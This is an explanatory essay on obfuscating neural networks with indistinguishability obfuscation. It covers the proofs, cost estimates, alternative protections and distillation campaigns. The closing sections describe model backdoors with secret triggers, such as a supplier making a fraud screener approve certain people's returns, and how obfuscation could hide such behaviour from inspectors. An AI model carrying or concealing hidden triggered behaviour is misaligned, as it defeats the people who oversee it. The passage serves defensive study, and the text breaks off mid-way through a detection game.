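Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to control. Newhouse and colleagues trained one with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10, but it reached only 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy raised the bound to 10^264. In use, the model stayed far from this worst case. Its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

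Theorem 3.6 needs a finite L only for inputs between 0 and 1. The usual attention mechanism in transformers has a finite L on that range, though not over all real inputs. The simple product formula does not give this L for attention.

### Why language models avoid the problem

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kalavasis and colleagues represent each token by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's position and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the third would be 0, 0, 1, 0.

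Every number entering the network is therefore already a bit. The converted network uses only one copy of the circuit and doesn't need ramps, extra samples or a median. The gate formulas are exact on bits, so the network gives the same output as the circuit on every sequence of tokens. L is irrelevant because no permitted input lies between two others. The new network's size is proportional to the circuit's.

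A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The circuit can give each probability to m binary places, with an error of at most 2^(−m) whatever the value of L. Calculating the probabilities involves exponentials, which a finite circuit can only approximate. But a computer running the original model rounds them too, and if the circuit copies that rounding step by step, its outputs match the computer's exactly.

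Someone who has the converted network can enter 0.5 in place of a bit. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) wrote the encryption scheme AES-128 as a ReLU network in the natural way, and recovered secret key material every time by querying it with numbers other than 0 and 1. They also designed a protective layer that adds few units, and proved it secure for exact real arithmetic.

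However, computers use finite precision. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the protective layer fails to round to a bit, and used it to recover the first round key of the protected AES-128 in 128 queries. The attack worked in all four number formats they tried, from 16 to 64 bits. Limiting every input to between 0 and 1 before rounding blocks the attack, but it remains unknown whether the repaired design is secure in finite precision.

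These attacks matter most when users can query a network but can't see its weights. Someone who has the obfuscated circuit could convert it into a network themselves and try fractional inputs, so anything those inputs reveal could already be learned from the circuit.

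## What the theorem for neural networks guarantees

Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem is that if iO exists for Boolean circuits, then an obfuscation procedure exists for neural networks. They never define obfuscation for networks, but they ask informally for a new network that behaves like the old one, runs about as efficiently and is hard to understand. The exact guarantee has to be taken from the proof, and it concerns pairs of networks.

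### The proof

Write Circ(f) for the circuit made from a network f with k bits per input, and Net(C) for the network made from a circuit C. The obfuscated network is

Net(iO(λ, Circ(f))).

The proof combines three facts:

1. Circ and Net run in polynomial time, so the whole procedure does too.
2. iO hides which of two equal-size, functionally equivalent circuits it received.
3. An efficient step applied afterwards cannot undo the hiding.

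The lecture notes *Indistinguishability and Pseudo-Randomness* call the last fact "closure under efficient operations". To see why it holds, suppose a distinguisher D can tell Net(iO(λ, C₀)) from Net(iO(λ, C₁)). Then someone given an obfuscated circuit could apply Net to it, run D on the result, and so tell the two obfuscated circuits apart with the same advantage. This would contradict the security of iO.

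This argument requires Net to use no information about the original network beyond the obfuscated circuit. It fails if a developer chooses k for each network according to its Lipschitz constant, because anyone could then read k from the finished network and estimate how steep the original was.

If Circ(f₀) and Circ(f₁) have the same size, the same numbers of input and output bits, and the same output on each of the 2^(nk) inputs, then the obfuscated versions of f₀ and f₁ are computationally indistinguishable.

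With exact arithmetic, the circuits agree if the networks agree whenever every input is a multiple of 1/2^k below 1. The networks may differ in between. For k = 3, take a network that always outputs 0 and the network

t(x) = ReLU(x − 1/8) − 2 ReLU(x − 3/16) + ReLU(x − 1/4).

The graph of t is a tent that rises from 0 at 1/8 to 1/16 at 3/16 and returns to 0 at 1/4. The three-bit circuits take only multiples of 1/8 as inputs, and both networks output 0 at those points. After the conversion, both circuits therefore compute the same function, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable after padding.

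If someone knows a multiple of 1/2^k at which f₀ and f₁ differ, they can tell the obfuscated networks apart by running them there. If the networks differ only on inputs that nobody can find, and there are only polynomially many such inputs, the theorem of Boyle and colleagues guarantees that the obfuscated networks can't be told apart. Cryptographers still rely on this theorem, for example in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025). Two separately trained networks are very unlikely to differ on so few inputs unless someone has arranged it.

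The theorem gives the obfuscated network only the guarantee of iO, which is weaker than the black-box standard that a model reveal nothing beyond its answers to queries. It therefore does not support Kalavasis and colleagues' further suggestion that companies could publish obfuscated models meeting this standard.

### Reordered units

The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its function is to reorder the units in a hidden layer and move their weights with them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) surveys this and many similar changes. A layer of d units has d! possible orders, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. For 1,000 units that is about 4 × 10^2567, so an owner could store about 8,500 bits in the order, enough for a customer's name and address.

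In exact arithmetic, a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units therefore give equivalent circuits, and after padding to equal size the theorem applies, so nobody could read the customer's name from the obfuscated network. The same is true of rescaling, if the computer can store the new weights exactly. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant and halving its outgoing weights works, but a factor of 3 usually doesn't, because dividing by 3 usually gives weights with no finite binary expansion.

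But hiding the order and scale doesn't require iO. The owner could rescale each unit to a standard size and then sort the units by their incoming weights, which would turn all these versions into the same network. For some networks, there is nothing else to hide from someone who knows the architecture. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function, and that the weights can then be reconstructed from the function, up to those changes.

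Such reconstruction is not always efficient. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that if LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network with a certain constant number of layers, even approximately and with queries of its choice. Some networks therefore still have information for an obfuscator to protect.

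### The same pair with rounding

Most computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) uses the numbers 10^30, −10^30 and 1 as an example. Suppose three hidden units contribute these numbers to an output. Adding them in this order gives 1. If the computer adds −10^30 and 1 first, rounding removes the 1, and the total is 0.

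The order usually affects only the last bits of a long sum, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains. Some of these differences disappear when the computer later rounds to fewer digits, but others reach the output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models' answers diverged significantly when the hardware or batch size changed, even though the models always chose the likeliest next token. Two circuits are inequivalent if they differ in even one output bit on one input, so if Circ copies the computer's rounding step by step, the theorem may no longer apply to the pair after the units are reordered.

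*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines an order as a sequence of additions, each of which replaces two numbers with their rounded sum. Under this definition, three numbers can be added in three orders and ten numbers in about 2.6 billion. A circuit has to fix one order, so developers who want to claim that two rounded networks are equivalent have to specify the order of every sum. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes the same requirement for verifying such networks in general.

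One remedy is to add all the numbers exactly and round once at the end. *CertiSum* (2026) uses this method so that training gives identical results on different machines. In the example, a register with 100 bits and a sign can hold every intermediate total, so the answer is 1 in any order. A circuit that adds this way makes the reordered networks equivalent again, though its answers may differ in the last bits from those of the computer that ran the original network.

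### Fine-tuned copies and equal accuracy

Fine-tuning continues a network's training on new examples to change its outputs. The theorem would cover a network and its fine-tuned copy only if training had changed the weights without changing any output of the circuit. The definition of iO gives the attacker both unobfuscated circuits, so one input on which they disagree is enough to identify which one was obfuscated. If the original network gives an image a score of 0.62 and the fine-tuned copy gives it 0.71, the attacker can run the obfuscated network on that image and see which score it returns.

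Equal accuracy doesn't make two classifiers equivalent either. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate on 10,000 test images make 500 mistakes each, and if these are on different images, the classifiers disagree on 1,000. Even perfect agreement on the test images would be weak evidence that they agree on all 2^6272 possible images with 28 × 28 pixels and 256 brightness levels.

Two classifiers that always give the same label can still fail the equivalence condition, because Kalavasis and colleagues obfuscate the network that calculates a score between 0 and 1, and compare the score with 1/2 only afterwards. For example, replacing every score s with 1/4 + s/2 never changes the label, but it changes almost every score, and the user can see the scores. If a developer put the comparison inside the circuit before obfuscating it, the two classifiers would be equivalent. The obfuscated network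 would then hide more, but users would no longer learn how confident the classifier was.

### Different architectures

Under the theorem, obfuscation can also hide which architecture the developer used. For inputs between 0 and 1, the two-unit network max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) computes the same function as the single unit max(0, x), because its second unit always outputs 0 there. Once the smaller network's circuit is padded to match the larger one's size, an observer can't tell whether the original had one unit or two. Anyone can count the layers and units of an obfuscated network, so the guarantee implies that those counts can't reveal the original architecture.

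The theorem also covers larger networks, as long as their circuits give the same output on every input. It still applies if a developer removes only units that never affect the output. In practice, developers who prune networks usually remove weights that have a small effect, which changes some outputs, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why approximate equality is not enough

A guarantee for networks that are nearly the same would be useful, but no obfuscator that changes outputs by less than one half can make every two networks indistinguishable when their outputs never differ by more than 0.001. Suppose one could, and apply it to 1,001 networks that ignore their input, the first always giving 0, the next 0.001, and so on up to 1. Each obfuscated network would be indistinguishable from the next, so the first would be indistinguishable from the last. But anyone can tell those two apart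 by running each once.

A distinguisher with advantage 1 against the two ends must have an advantage of at least 1/1,000 against some pair of neighbours, because the 1,000 differences must add up to 1. This advantage is not negligible, so no obfuscator can meet the guarantee. The same argument rules out any fixed gap, and any gap that shrinks only as one over a polynomial in λ.

A definition for approximately equal networks would therefore need a much smaller gap or a weaker promise. *Constructions for Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) uses a smaller gap for quantum circuits, calling two circuits approximately equivalent if the distance between them, by some chosen measure, is negligible in the number of qubits. With a gap of 2^(−λ), the chain from 0 to 1 has 2^λ steps, and a negligible advantage at each step no longer leads to a contradiction. But such a definition would not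 cover a network and its fine-tuned copy, which are much further apart.

The alternative is to let the attacker's advantage grow with the gap between the networks. For a gap of 0.001, the definition would have to allow an advantage of at least 0.001. An attacker with that advantage could almost certainly identify which network was obfuscated after seeing a few million obfuscated copies of it, so the owner would have to limit how many copies they released.

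Any such definition also needs a measure of distance. An average over typical inputs is a poor choice, because two networks that differ on one image in a million have a tiny average distance, and an attacker can find such an image by trying a few million. Rounding the outputs helps only if the two networks' outputs round to the same value on every input, which makes the rounded circuits exactly equivalent. Outputs that are very close can still round to different values. To two decimal places, 0.6149 becomes 0.61 and 0.6151 becomes 0.62.

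The method of Boyle and colleagues also fails for networks that differ on very many inputs. Each time their binary search halves the range of inputs, the attacker's advantage may split between the halves, but the inputs on which the circuits differ also split, so in at least one half the ratio of advantage to differing inputs stays roughly the same. This keeps the advantage large enough to measure when the number of differing inputs is polynomial. If there are 2^100 of them, however, each might contribute only about 2^(−100) to the advantage, which is too little to measure.

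### Whether obfuscating networks would give iO for circuits

The theorem derives obfuscation for networks from obfuscation for circuits. For the converse, suppose an obfuscator for ReLU networks made any two networks of equal size indistinguishable if they agreed on all real inputs. One could then obfuscate a circuit by replacing its gates with ReLU units, obfuscating the resulting network and converting it back into a circuit.

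The gate formulas turn the earlier circuits A = (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3) and B′ = x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x3)) into networks that agree on bits but can differ on fractional inputs. If all three inputs are 0.75, each AND gate in A gives 0.5, and the OR gate gives 1. In B′ the OR gate also gives 1, but the last AND gate gives 0.75. The two networks compute different functions, so the assumed obfuscator's guarantee does not apply to this pair.

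A construction by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi, which Chen and colleagues describe, removes the difference. Its purpose was to show that networks are hard to learn from real-valued examples, but it works here too. It rounds each input as well as a continuous function can, and subtracts a penalty wherever the rounding is incomplete. With the same clamp function that reads bits from a real number, one can use

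r(z) = clamp(4z − 3/2) and p(z) = clamp(8z − 2) − clamp(8z − 5).

The function r is 0 up to 3/8 and 1 from 5/8. The penalty p is 1 between those two points and falls to 0 at 1/4 and 3/4. If N is the network made from a circuit C with one output bit, the new network is

g(z1, …, zn) = ReLU(N(r(z1), …, r(zn)) − p(z1) − … − p(zn)).

If any input lies between 3/8 and 5/8, the penalty is at least 1, and since N never outputs more than 1, g is 0. Otherwise N receives only bits and has the same output as C. The penalty doesn't depend on C, so equivalent circuits produce networks that agree on every real input. For inputs of 0.75, the networks for A and B′ now both output 1, and for inputs of 0.5 they both output 0. When the inputs are bits, the penalty is 0 and g equals C.

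Under this definition, the converse therefore holds, and an obfuscator for networks yields one for circuits. One pads the two networks to equal size, obfuscates them, and converts each into a circuit that accepts only bits and outputs 1 when the network's output exceeds one half. The obfuscated network may be inaccurate, as long as its error on bit inputs is always below one half. The procedure of Kalavasis and colleagues meets the same definition if it uses exact arithmetic and pads all circuits from networks of a given size to a common size. So an obfuscator for networks exists if and only if one for circuits does, and obfuscating networks in general is no easier than obfuscating circuits, up to polynomial overhead.

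Checking the condition is no easier for networks. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar penalty to turn a 3-SAT formula into a network. For a formula with s clauses, the penalty has weight 3s + 1, which outweighs any gain from fractional inputs. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs 0 on every real input. An efficient test for whether two networks agree everywhere would therefore solve 3-SAT.

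### What happens to features and fine-tuning

Developers often reuse parts of a trained network. The early layers of an image classifier may respond to edges and textures, and someone with a different task can keep those layers and train new ones on top. Kalavasis and colleagues list preventing such reuse as one benefit of obfuscation. The units of the obfuscated network read the input bits, compute the gates of an obfuscated circuit, and take the median. With the constructions based on functional encryption, most of the values inside the network are pieces of ciphertexts and keys, and no layer corresponds to edges or textures.

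Ordinary fine-tuning fails for a related reason. It changes many weights slightly and relies on the output changing slightly too. An AND gate computes ReLU(a + b − 1), so when a and b are both 0, small changes to its weights don't affect its output. If training moves the constant from −1 to −0.9, the gate outputs 0.1 instead of 0 for the bits 1 and 0, and the next gates receive a number that isn't a bit. If that number is part of a ciphertext, decryption is likely to produce nonsense rather than a slightly different answer.

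Some networks of logic gates can be trained. *∂𝔹 nets* (2023) trains them with "soft bits", which can take any value from 0 to 1 and count as true above one half, and converts these to ordinary bits after training. But it uses functions chosen to have gradients that can guide learning, and training determines what the gates compute. The gates in an obfuscated network already carry out a fixed cryptographic computation, in which values between 0 and 1 have no meaning.

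The owner can still fine-tune the original network and obfuscate it again. A customer who has only the obfuscated version can add layers before or after it, but those layers have to work with its inputs and final outputs.

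## What it would cost to obfuscate a real network

Nobody appears to have put a neural network through a general-purpose indistinguishability obfuscator. The programs researchers have obfuscated are thousands of times smaller than a simple digit classifier, and most still took hours or days to process. The computation required depends on how many gates a circuit has, how many input bits it reads and how many layers of gates lie between input and output. For neural networks, the number of input bits is the biggest obstacle.

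### Implementations from 2014 to 2018

Apon, Huang and colleagues presented the first implementation in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (2014). On a rented machine with 32 cores, they obfuscated a 16-bit password checker whose whole truth table would fit in 8 kilobytes. The obfuscated program took up 31 GB and needed three hours to check one password.

| Program | Time to obfuscate | Time per run | Size |
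|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit password checker (Apon and colleagues) | 7 hours | 3 hours | 31 GB |
| 80-bit password checker (a later system, 5Gen) | 3.3 hours | 3 minutes | 8.3 GB |
| 80-bit pattern matcher with over 100 states (2017) | 23 days | 25 minutes | 9 TB |
| 32-bit conjunction (2018) | 7 minutes | 0.043 seconds | under 6 GB |
| 64-bit conjunction (2018) | 6.7 hours | 2.5 seconds | 750 GB |

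Both password checkers relied on multilinear maps that attackers later broke. Halevi, Halevi and colleagues (2017) built the pattern matcher in *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding*. It can check, for example, whether an input contains any of 100 secret strings. To make it feasible, they left out the defence against mixed inputs, so it is secure only for programs that read each part of the input once. Including the defence would have multiplied their parameters by at least several hundred. Even without it, the obfuscator needed 400 GB of memory, and they did not expect any implementation of the schemes then available to go much further.

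The size of an obfuscated conjunction is a poor guide to the resources iO would need. A conjunction accepts an input if certain bits match a secret pattern and ignores the other bits. Popular accounts of iO sometimes put the size of an obfuscated 32-bit conjunction at about a dozen gigabytes, a figure that probably comes from an early version of *Implementing Conjunction Obfuscation under Entropic Ring LWE* by Cousins, Di Crescenzo and colleagues. The version published in 2018 gives sizes between 5.85 and 37.9 GB, depending on the security level. The paper's obfuscator handles only conjunctions, and it gives those black-box protection as long as the pattern is hard to guess. Obfuscating general circuits is much harder.

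In the same experiments, doubling the input length from 32 bits to 64 increased the size of the program from 37.9 to 748 GB, a factor of 20, at about the same estimated resistance to lattice attacks. If each further doubling had the same effect, a conjunction over the 6,272 bits of a small greyscale image would take up about 280 million terabytes, though this is a crude extrapolation from two points. Cousins and colleagues used obfuscated conjunctions to recognise handwritten characters, the closest these early systems came to an obfuscated classifier. They first compressed each image to a few summary numbers and then tested whether each number fell within a set range.

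### Figures for the current candidates

Buterin estimates that schemes with reasonably well-founded security proofs run in time "somewhere over" λ^10, with λ usually between 100 and 120. He also writes that an actual run would outlast the universe, which implies many more than λ^10 steps. At a billion steps a second, a run as long as the universe's present age would take more than 4 × 10^26 steps, which is more than λ^13 for λ = 100.

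Diamond iO appears to be the only recent candidate with a published benchmark. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, obfuscating a circuit with four input bits, which has only 16 possible inputs, can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file.

Even that benchmark makes the scheme look better than it is. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami said that the implementation hid a stored key rather than a whole circuit and supported only linear homomorphic operations. The team had also found that its pseudorandom function could not be proved secure, and Suegami warned that the parameters might be too optimistic.

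In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Suegami and colleagues estimate the running time of the complete scheme. They make the step from functional encryption to iO at least 2^118 times faster than the older recursion, so that it takes less than 10^(−31) per cent of the estimated total. Decryption takes nearly all the rest. Even if the improved step took only a billionth of a second, the whole run would last more than 10^24 seconds, or about 30 million billion years. Buterin calls Diamond iO's running time "planetary" rather than "galactic" and thinks a few more optimisations might make it usable for some purposes, but on these estimates the optimisations would have to be very large.

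PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap for 2026, set a goal of demonstrating obfuscation with 64 input bits by the third quarter, or at least estimating the hardware it would need.

Local mixing starts by making the circuit reversible, which only doubles the number of gates. The later steps add many more gates, and Buterin writes that the designers accept a higher overhead in the hope of better security. Without a security proof, nobody can calculate how much mixing is enough, so any estimate of the final size depends on attacks that people have yet to try.

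### Counting a network's gates

Most of a network's computation is multiplying a number by a weight and adding the product to a running total. Suppose the number and the weight each have 8 bits and the total has 32.

With AND, OR and NOT gates, adding two bits takes four gates: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) gives the sum, and the a AND b inside it is also the carry. Adding three bits takes nine. To multiply two 8-bit numbers by the school method, 64 AND gates produce eight rows of bits. Adding up the rows takes 48 three-bit additions and eight two-bit additions, so the multiplication uses

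64 + 48 × 9 + 8 × 4 = 528 gates.

Adding the product to a 32-bit total that may be negative takes 31 additions of three bits and one addition of two bits, or 283 gates. One multiply-and-add therefore needs about 800 gates.

If a weight is fixed, the circuit can skip the rows for its zero bits, which saves about half the multiplication on average. But the circuit's size then depends on the weights, and iO doesn't hide size. Padding the circuit to hide that dependence gives up much of the saving.

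| Circuit | Gates |
|---|---|
| Any function from 4 bits to one bit | at most about 64 |
| Comparing an 80-bit input with 100 stored strings | about 8,000 |
| Digit classifier with 100,000 weights | about 80 million |
| Language model with a trillion weights, one token | about 8 × 10^14 |

Halevi and colleagues' pattern matcher could handle tasks roughly like the comparison with 100 strings. Treating that matcher as a circuit overstates what their method could do, since it did not work for circuits in general. Even so, the digit classifier is 10,000 times larger than the comparison, and the language model is 100 billion times larger.

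The last row assumes that the model uses every weight once. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token needs fewer multiplications, but its circuit still has to contain all the weights. A text of 1,000 tokens multiplies the count by about 1,000, before adding the operations that compare tokens. Since a circuit has no memory between runs, the user has to enter the whole text again for each new token.

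Suppose an obfuscator needed only a microsecond and a kilobyte per gate, far better than anything above. The digit classifier would take 80 seconds per image and need 80 GB of storage. The language model would take 25 years per token and need 800 petabytes.

### Why long inputs are worse than large circuits

Garg and colleagues used a method for deep circuits in 2013 that would keep most of those gates out of the obfuscator. The user runs the network under fully homomorphic encryption, and the obfuscated program only checks that computation and decrypts the answer. With a SNARK, a short proof that is quick to check even for a very long computation, the obfuscated program could be nearly the same size for the digit classifier and the language model. The user would still have to do all the homomorphic computation and produce the proof, and both are much slower than running the network unencrypted.

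Diamond iO's developers plan to do this, but it requires a stronger kind of obfuscation than plain iO. SNARK proofs of false statements exist, although nobody can find them efficiently. Two programs that hide different keys can therefore disagree on inputs that contain such proofs, and the definition of iO covers only programs that agree on every input.

It also makes the input longer. *MachinaIO*, a project proposal signed by Sora and Enrico, identifies input size as the biggest bottleneck. Lattice-based SNARKs are more than 10 kilobytes (80,000 bits) long, whereas the implementation could take only a few bits of input. Even the 64 bits on the 2026 roadmap are less than a thousandth of what the plan requires.

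Large inputs require a lot of computation because the recursion from functional encryption to iO adds another decryption for every input bit. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 6,272 bits, so the user would perform 6,273 decryptions in sequence.

Each of those decryptions also becomes slower, because the encryption scheme's own security parameter κ has to grow with the number of input bits. With the same values of λ and c, the earlier formula gives a κ of 51,984 for a 100-bit input and about 41 million for the image. If encryption time grew only as κ³, each operation would take nearly 500 million times as long.

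A developer could shrink the image to 14 × 14 black-and-white pixels. This would reduce the input to 196 bits and κ to about 105,000, but the network would lose some accuracy. For a language model, the main reduction comes from having the user enter tokens as numbers instead of the one-hot vectors that made the conversion exact. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a text of 1,000 tokens takes 100 million bits as one-hot vectors but 17,000 bits as numbers, at 17 bits per token. The circuit can expand the numbers into one-hot vectors itself.

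Diamond iO avoids the recursion but still has the problem with the proof. Sora and Enrico write that some parameters would have to grow on the order of 2^L for L input bits to match the security theorem. They plan to ignore this until they build something for production, arguing that smaller parameters do not automatically make an attack possible. That is reasonable for a prototype, but the benchmarked scheme lacks the full proof.

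Depth matters most for the obfuscators of the 2010s. Barrington's method can quadruple the length of the matrix program with every layer of gates, and a single layer of a digit classifier needs dozens of layers of gates. Fifty layers of gates would give about 10^30 matrices. Constructions that use randomised encodings avoid this by replacing a deep computation with many shallow ones. In Diamond iO, every multiplication enlarges the errors in the encodings, so a deeper computation needs larger numbers throughout. Diamond iO's developers hope to refresh the encodings before the errors grow too large. Local mixing works on a few gates at a time, so the computation it needs depends mainly on the size of the circuit, and long inputs are much less of a problem.

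### What people use instead

Companies that want to protect a model today have several less ambitious options, and each one relies on something that iO would do without.

| Method | What it protects | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Small secure chip | The weights, and optionally the program's structure, from the person running it | Nobody can open the chip or extract its keys |
| Trusted execution environment | A program and its data from the rest of the computer | The manufacturer, and a complex processor that may leak |
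| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted data or weights from the computer that processes them | Whoever holds the decryption key |
| Code scrambling | The operations in a compiled network from existing analysis tools | Attackers will not build better tools |

In *OBSCURE*, Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues tried the small chip on a neural network that classifies digits and has eight hidden layers of 100 units. The user's computer stores every intermediate value in encrypted form. It sends a few values at a time to the chip, which checks that they come from the same run and belong at that point in the program, does a short calculation and returns the encrypted result. If the chip is tamper-proof, the user learns nothing about the weights beyond what the network's outputs reveal. This doesn't contradict the impossibility of black-box obfuscation, because the program cannot run without the chip.

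Classifying one digit with a 120 MHz microcontroller would take an estimated 36.7 seconds. Compiling the network took between 9 minutes and 3 hours 40 minutes, depending on how much the chip could do at once. This is slow but usable for a network of roughly the size considered above. At the same classification time per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need between seven and eight years for each token. This mode leaves the architecture visible. For the cipher AES, hiding the structure as well increased the number of requests to the smallest chip from 290 to about 12,000.

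Trusted execution environments, such as Intel SGX and ARM TrustZone, run the whole program in a protected part of the main processor. They are much faster, but Mercadier and colleagues point out that the complexity of these environments has led to many side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signs such as timing or memory use. A chip that performs only a few simple operations is easier to defend.

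Homomorphic encryption lets a customer run a network whose weights are encrypted, but the answer is encrypted too, so the customer has to ask the owner to decrypt it. The owner must stay online and check each request, since a dishonest customer could submit the encrypted weights instead of an answer. A committee whose members each hold part of the key could replace the owner, but Sora and Enrico note that enough members could meet secretly and decrypt anything, and nobody would have an immediate way to detect it. They want iO because it would remove the need for a committee.

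Code scrambling needs the least computation and gives the weakest guarantee. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces simple arithmetic with longer expressions that mix arithmetic and logic. For example, x − y becomes (x XOR y) − 2 × ((NOT x) AND y). These identities hold for integers but not for the rounded numbers that networks use, so the paper's tool, FLOB, first converts each number into a longer exact form and rounds only at the end.

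After this treatment, a standard reverse-engineering tool could identify only 4.51% of the operations across seven networks, about 33 percentage points less than with earlier methods. Hu and colleagues present this as a way to make reverse engineering harder, not to prevent it. Programs that simplify such expressions already exist, and reverse-engineering tools may be updated to handle them.

### Whether the cost can fall far enough

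The optimists compare iO with SNARKs. Buterin suggests that iO may be where SNARKs were in 2010, known to be possible, and that researchers, with help from AI, can now remove one bottleneck after another. He hopes for an obfuscated program that takes a day on a powerful GPU. The host of Zero Knowledge is reminded of zero-knowledge proofs around 2018, when they were moving from theory into code and still seemed years from being usable. Much of the computation in lattice schemes runs well in parallel, so more GPUs would help.

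The comparison with SNARKs is encouraging but incomplete, because obfuscation may have less avoidable overhead to remove. Someone who produces a SNARK can do the computation on unencrypted data and then prove that it was correct. An obfuscated program's secrets must stay hidden from the machine that runs it, so the sensitive part of the computation has to remain encrypted throughout.

Progress has also been uneven. In 2017 researchers could obfuscate a restricted program with 80 input bits, while in 2025 a partial implementation of a more general scheme handled only four input bits. Much of the earlier work became obsolete when attackers broke the maps it relied on. Diamond iO could become obsolete too if attackers break the new assumptions its speed depends on, and faster hardware would not prevent that.

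Even small obfuscated programs are still far too slow to run. A GPU that performs 10^14 steps a second completes about 10^19 in a day. A program that would take longer than the age of the universe at a billion steps a second would need at least 50 million times fewer steps to finish on that GPU in a day. A day per run might be acceptable for counting the votes in an election, one of Buterin's examples. But a language model produces one token per run, so even if someone got a whole obfuscated model down to a day per run, a 500-word answer would take about two years.

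## What obfuscation would keep from copiers and inspectors

If it became practical to obfuscate a neural network and run the result, a company could distribute a working network that neither competitors nor safety inspectors could read. Competitors could still get much of its value by running it and training their own models on its answers. Inspectors would have to find or remove hidden behaviour without understanding the weights. This is possible for some kinds of function, but if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient method can detect hidden behaviour in every circuit.

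### Copying the file

An obfuscated network is an ordinary file that works without a key, so a customer can copy it, sell it or post it online.

Obfuscation would also make leaks harder to trace. Suppose the owner obfuscates the same network separately for 100 customers and records who received which file. A customer could obfuscate their file again before leaking it. Because the 100 files compute the same function, iO guarantees that, once they are padded to the same size, nobody can efficiently tell which one the leaked file came from. To trace the leak, the owner would have to make each customer's network answer differently on some inputs.

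Copiers would have trouble changing the obfuscated network, because ordinary fine-tuning would ruin it. If the developers had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, it would keep refusing them. But the copied file would not include filters that the developers run separately on their servers, unless they had built those filters into the circuit before obfuscating it.

### Imitating a model from its answers

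A competitor can also train a new model on an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

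In a joint advisory on large-scale distillation, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make similar accusations against six Chinese companies. For example, they say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They also say distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost. The campaigns they describe used the models' answers, not their weights, so obfuscating the weights would not have prevented them.

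A company that runs its own model can defend it against distillation, but only because it can see the requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

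Someone with an obfuscated file can query it in private. At one query per second each, 1,000 copies could produce 16 million outputs in under four and a half hours. The circuit has no memory between runs, so it can't keep a count of the queries.

The obfuscated file might also reveal more per question than a hosted service does. The obfuscated language model of Kalavasis and colleagues outputs a probability for every possible next token, which gives an imitator more information than the chosen token alone. A hosted service can keep a model's written reasoning from the user, though Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A circuit that produces one token per run would reveal each step of the reasoning, because the user has to enter it again for the next run. Developers could have the circuit choose the token and encrypt the reasoning between runs,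 but they would have to build this in before obfuscating.

Chen and colleagues' result on the hardness of learning implies that some networks can't be efficiently reconstructed from queries, if LWE is hard. But a competitor may need only a model that gives similar answers to the questions customers usually ask.

### Training data and trade secrets

Kalavasis and colleagues hope that obfuscation will protect training data, but it can protect only data that the model's answers do not reveal. If a diagnostic model completes a patient's record when someone types the first line, the obfuscated version will too. If the model gives noticeably higher confidence scores for patients whose records were in its training data, anyone who sees the scores can use them to guess who those patients were.

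The weights might also contain traces of the training data that never affect the network's answers. Because iO is a best-possible obfuscation, it hides those traces if an equally large network that computes the same function lacks them.

Since competitors could not build on the weights, they would have to pay to train their own model on the obfuscated model's answers. So obfuscation would protect the developers' methods better than it would protect the abilities those methods produced.

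### A game for detecting backdoors

Obfuscation is a more serious problem for inspectors, because it can make hidden behaviour undetectable even to someone who sees all the weights. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, but its supplier has secretly made it approve every return from certain people.

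An inspector who can't find a backdoor in the model may still be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The game uses a class F of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1, and a small number ε that limits how much the attacker may change.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f from F.
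2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
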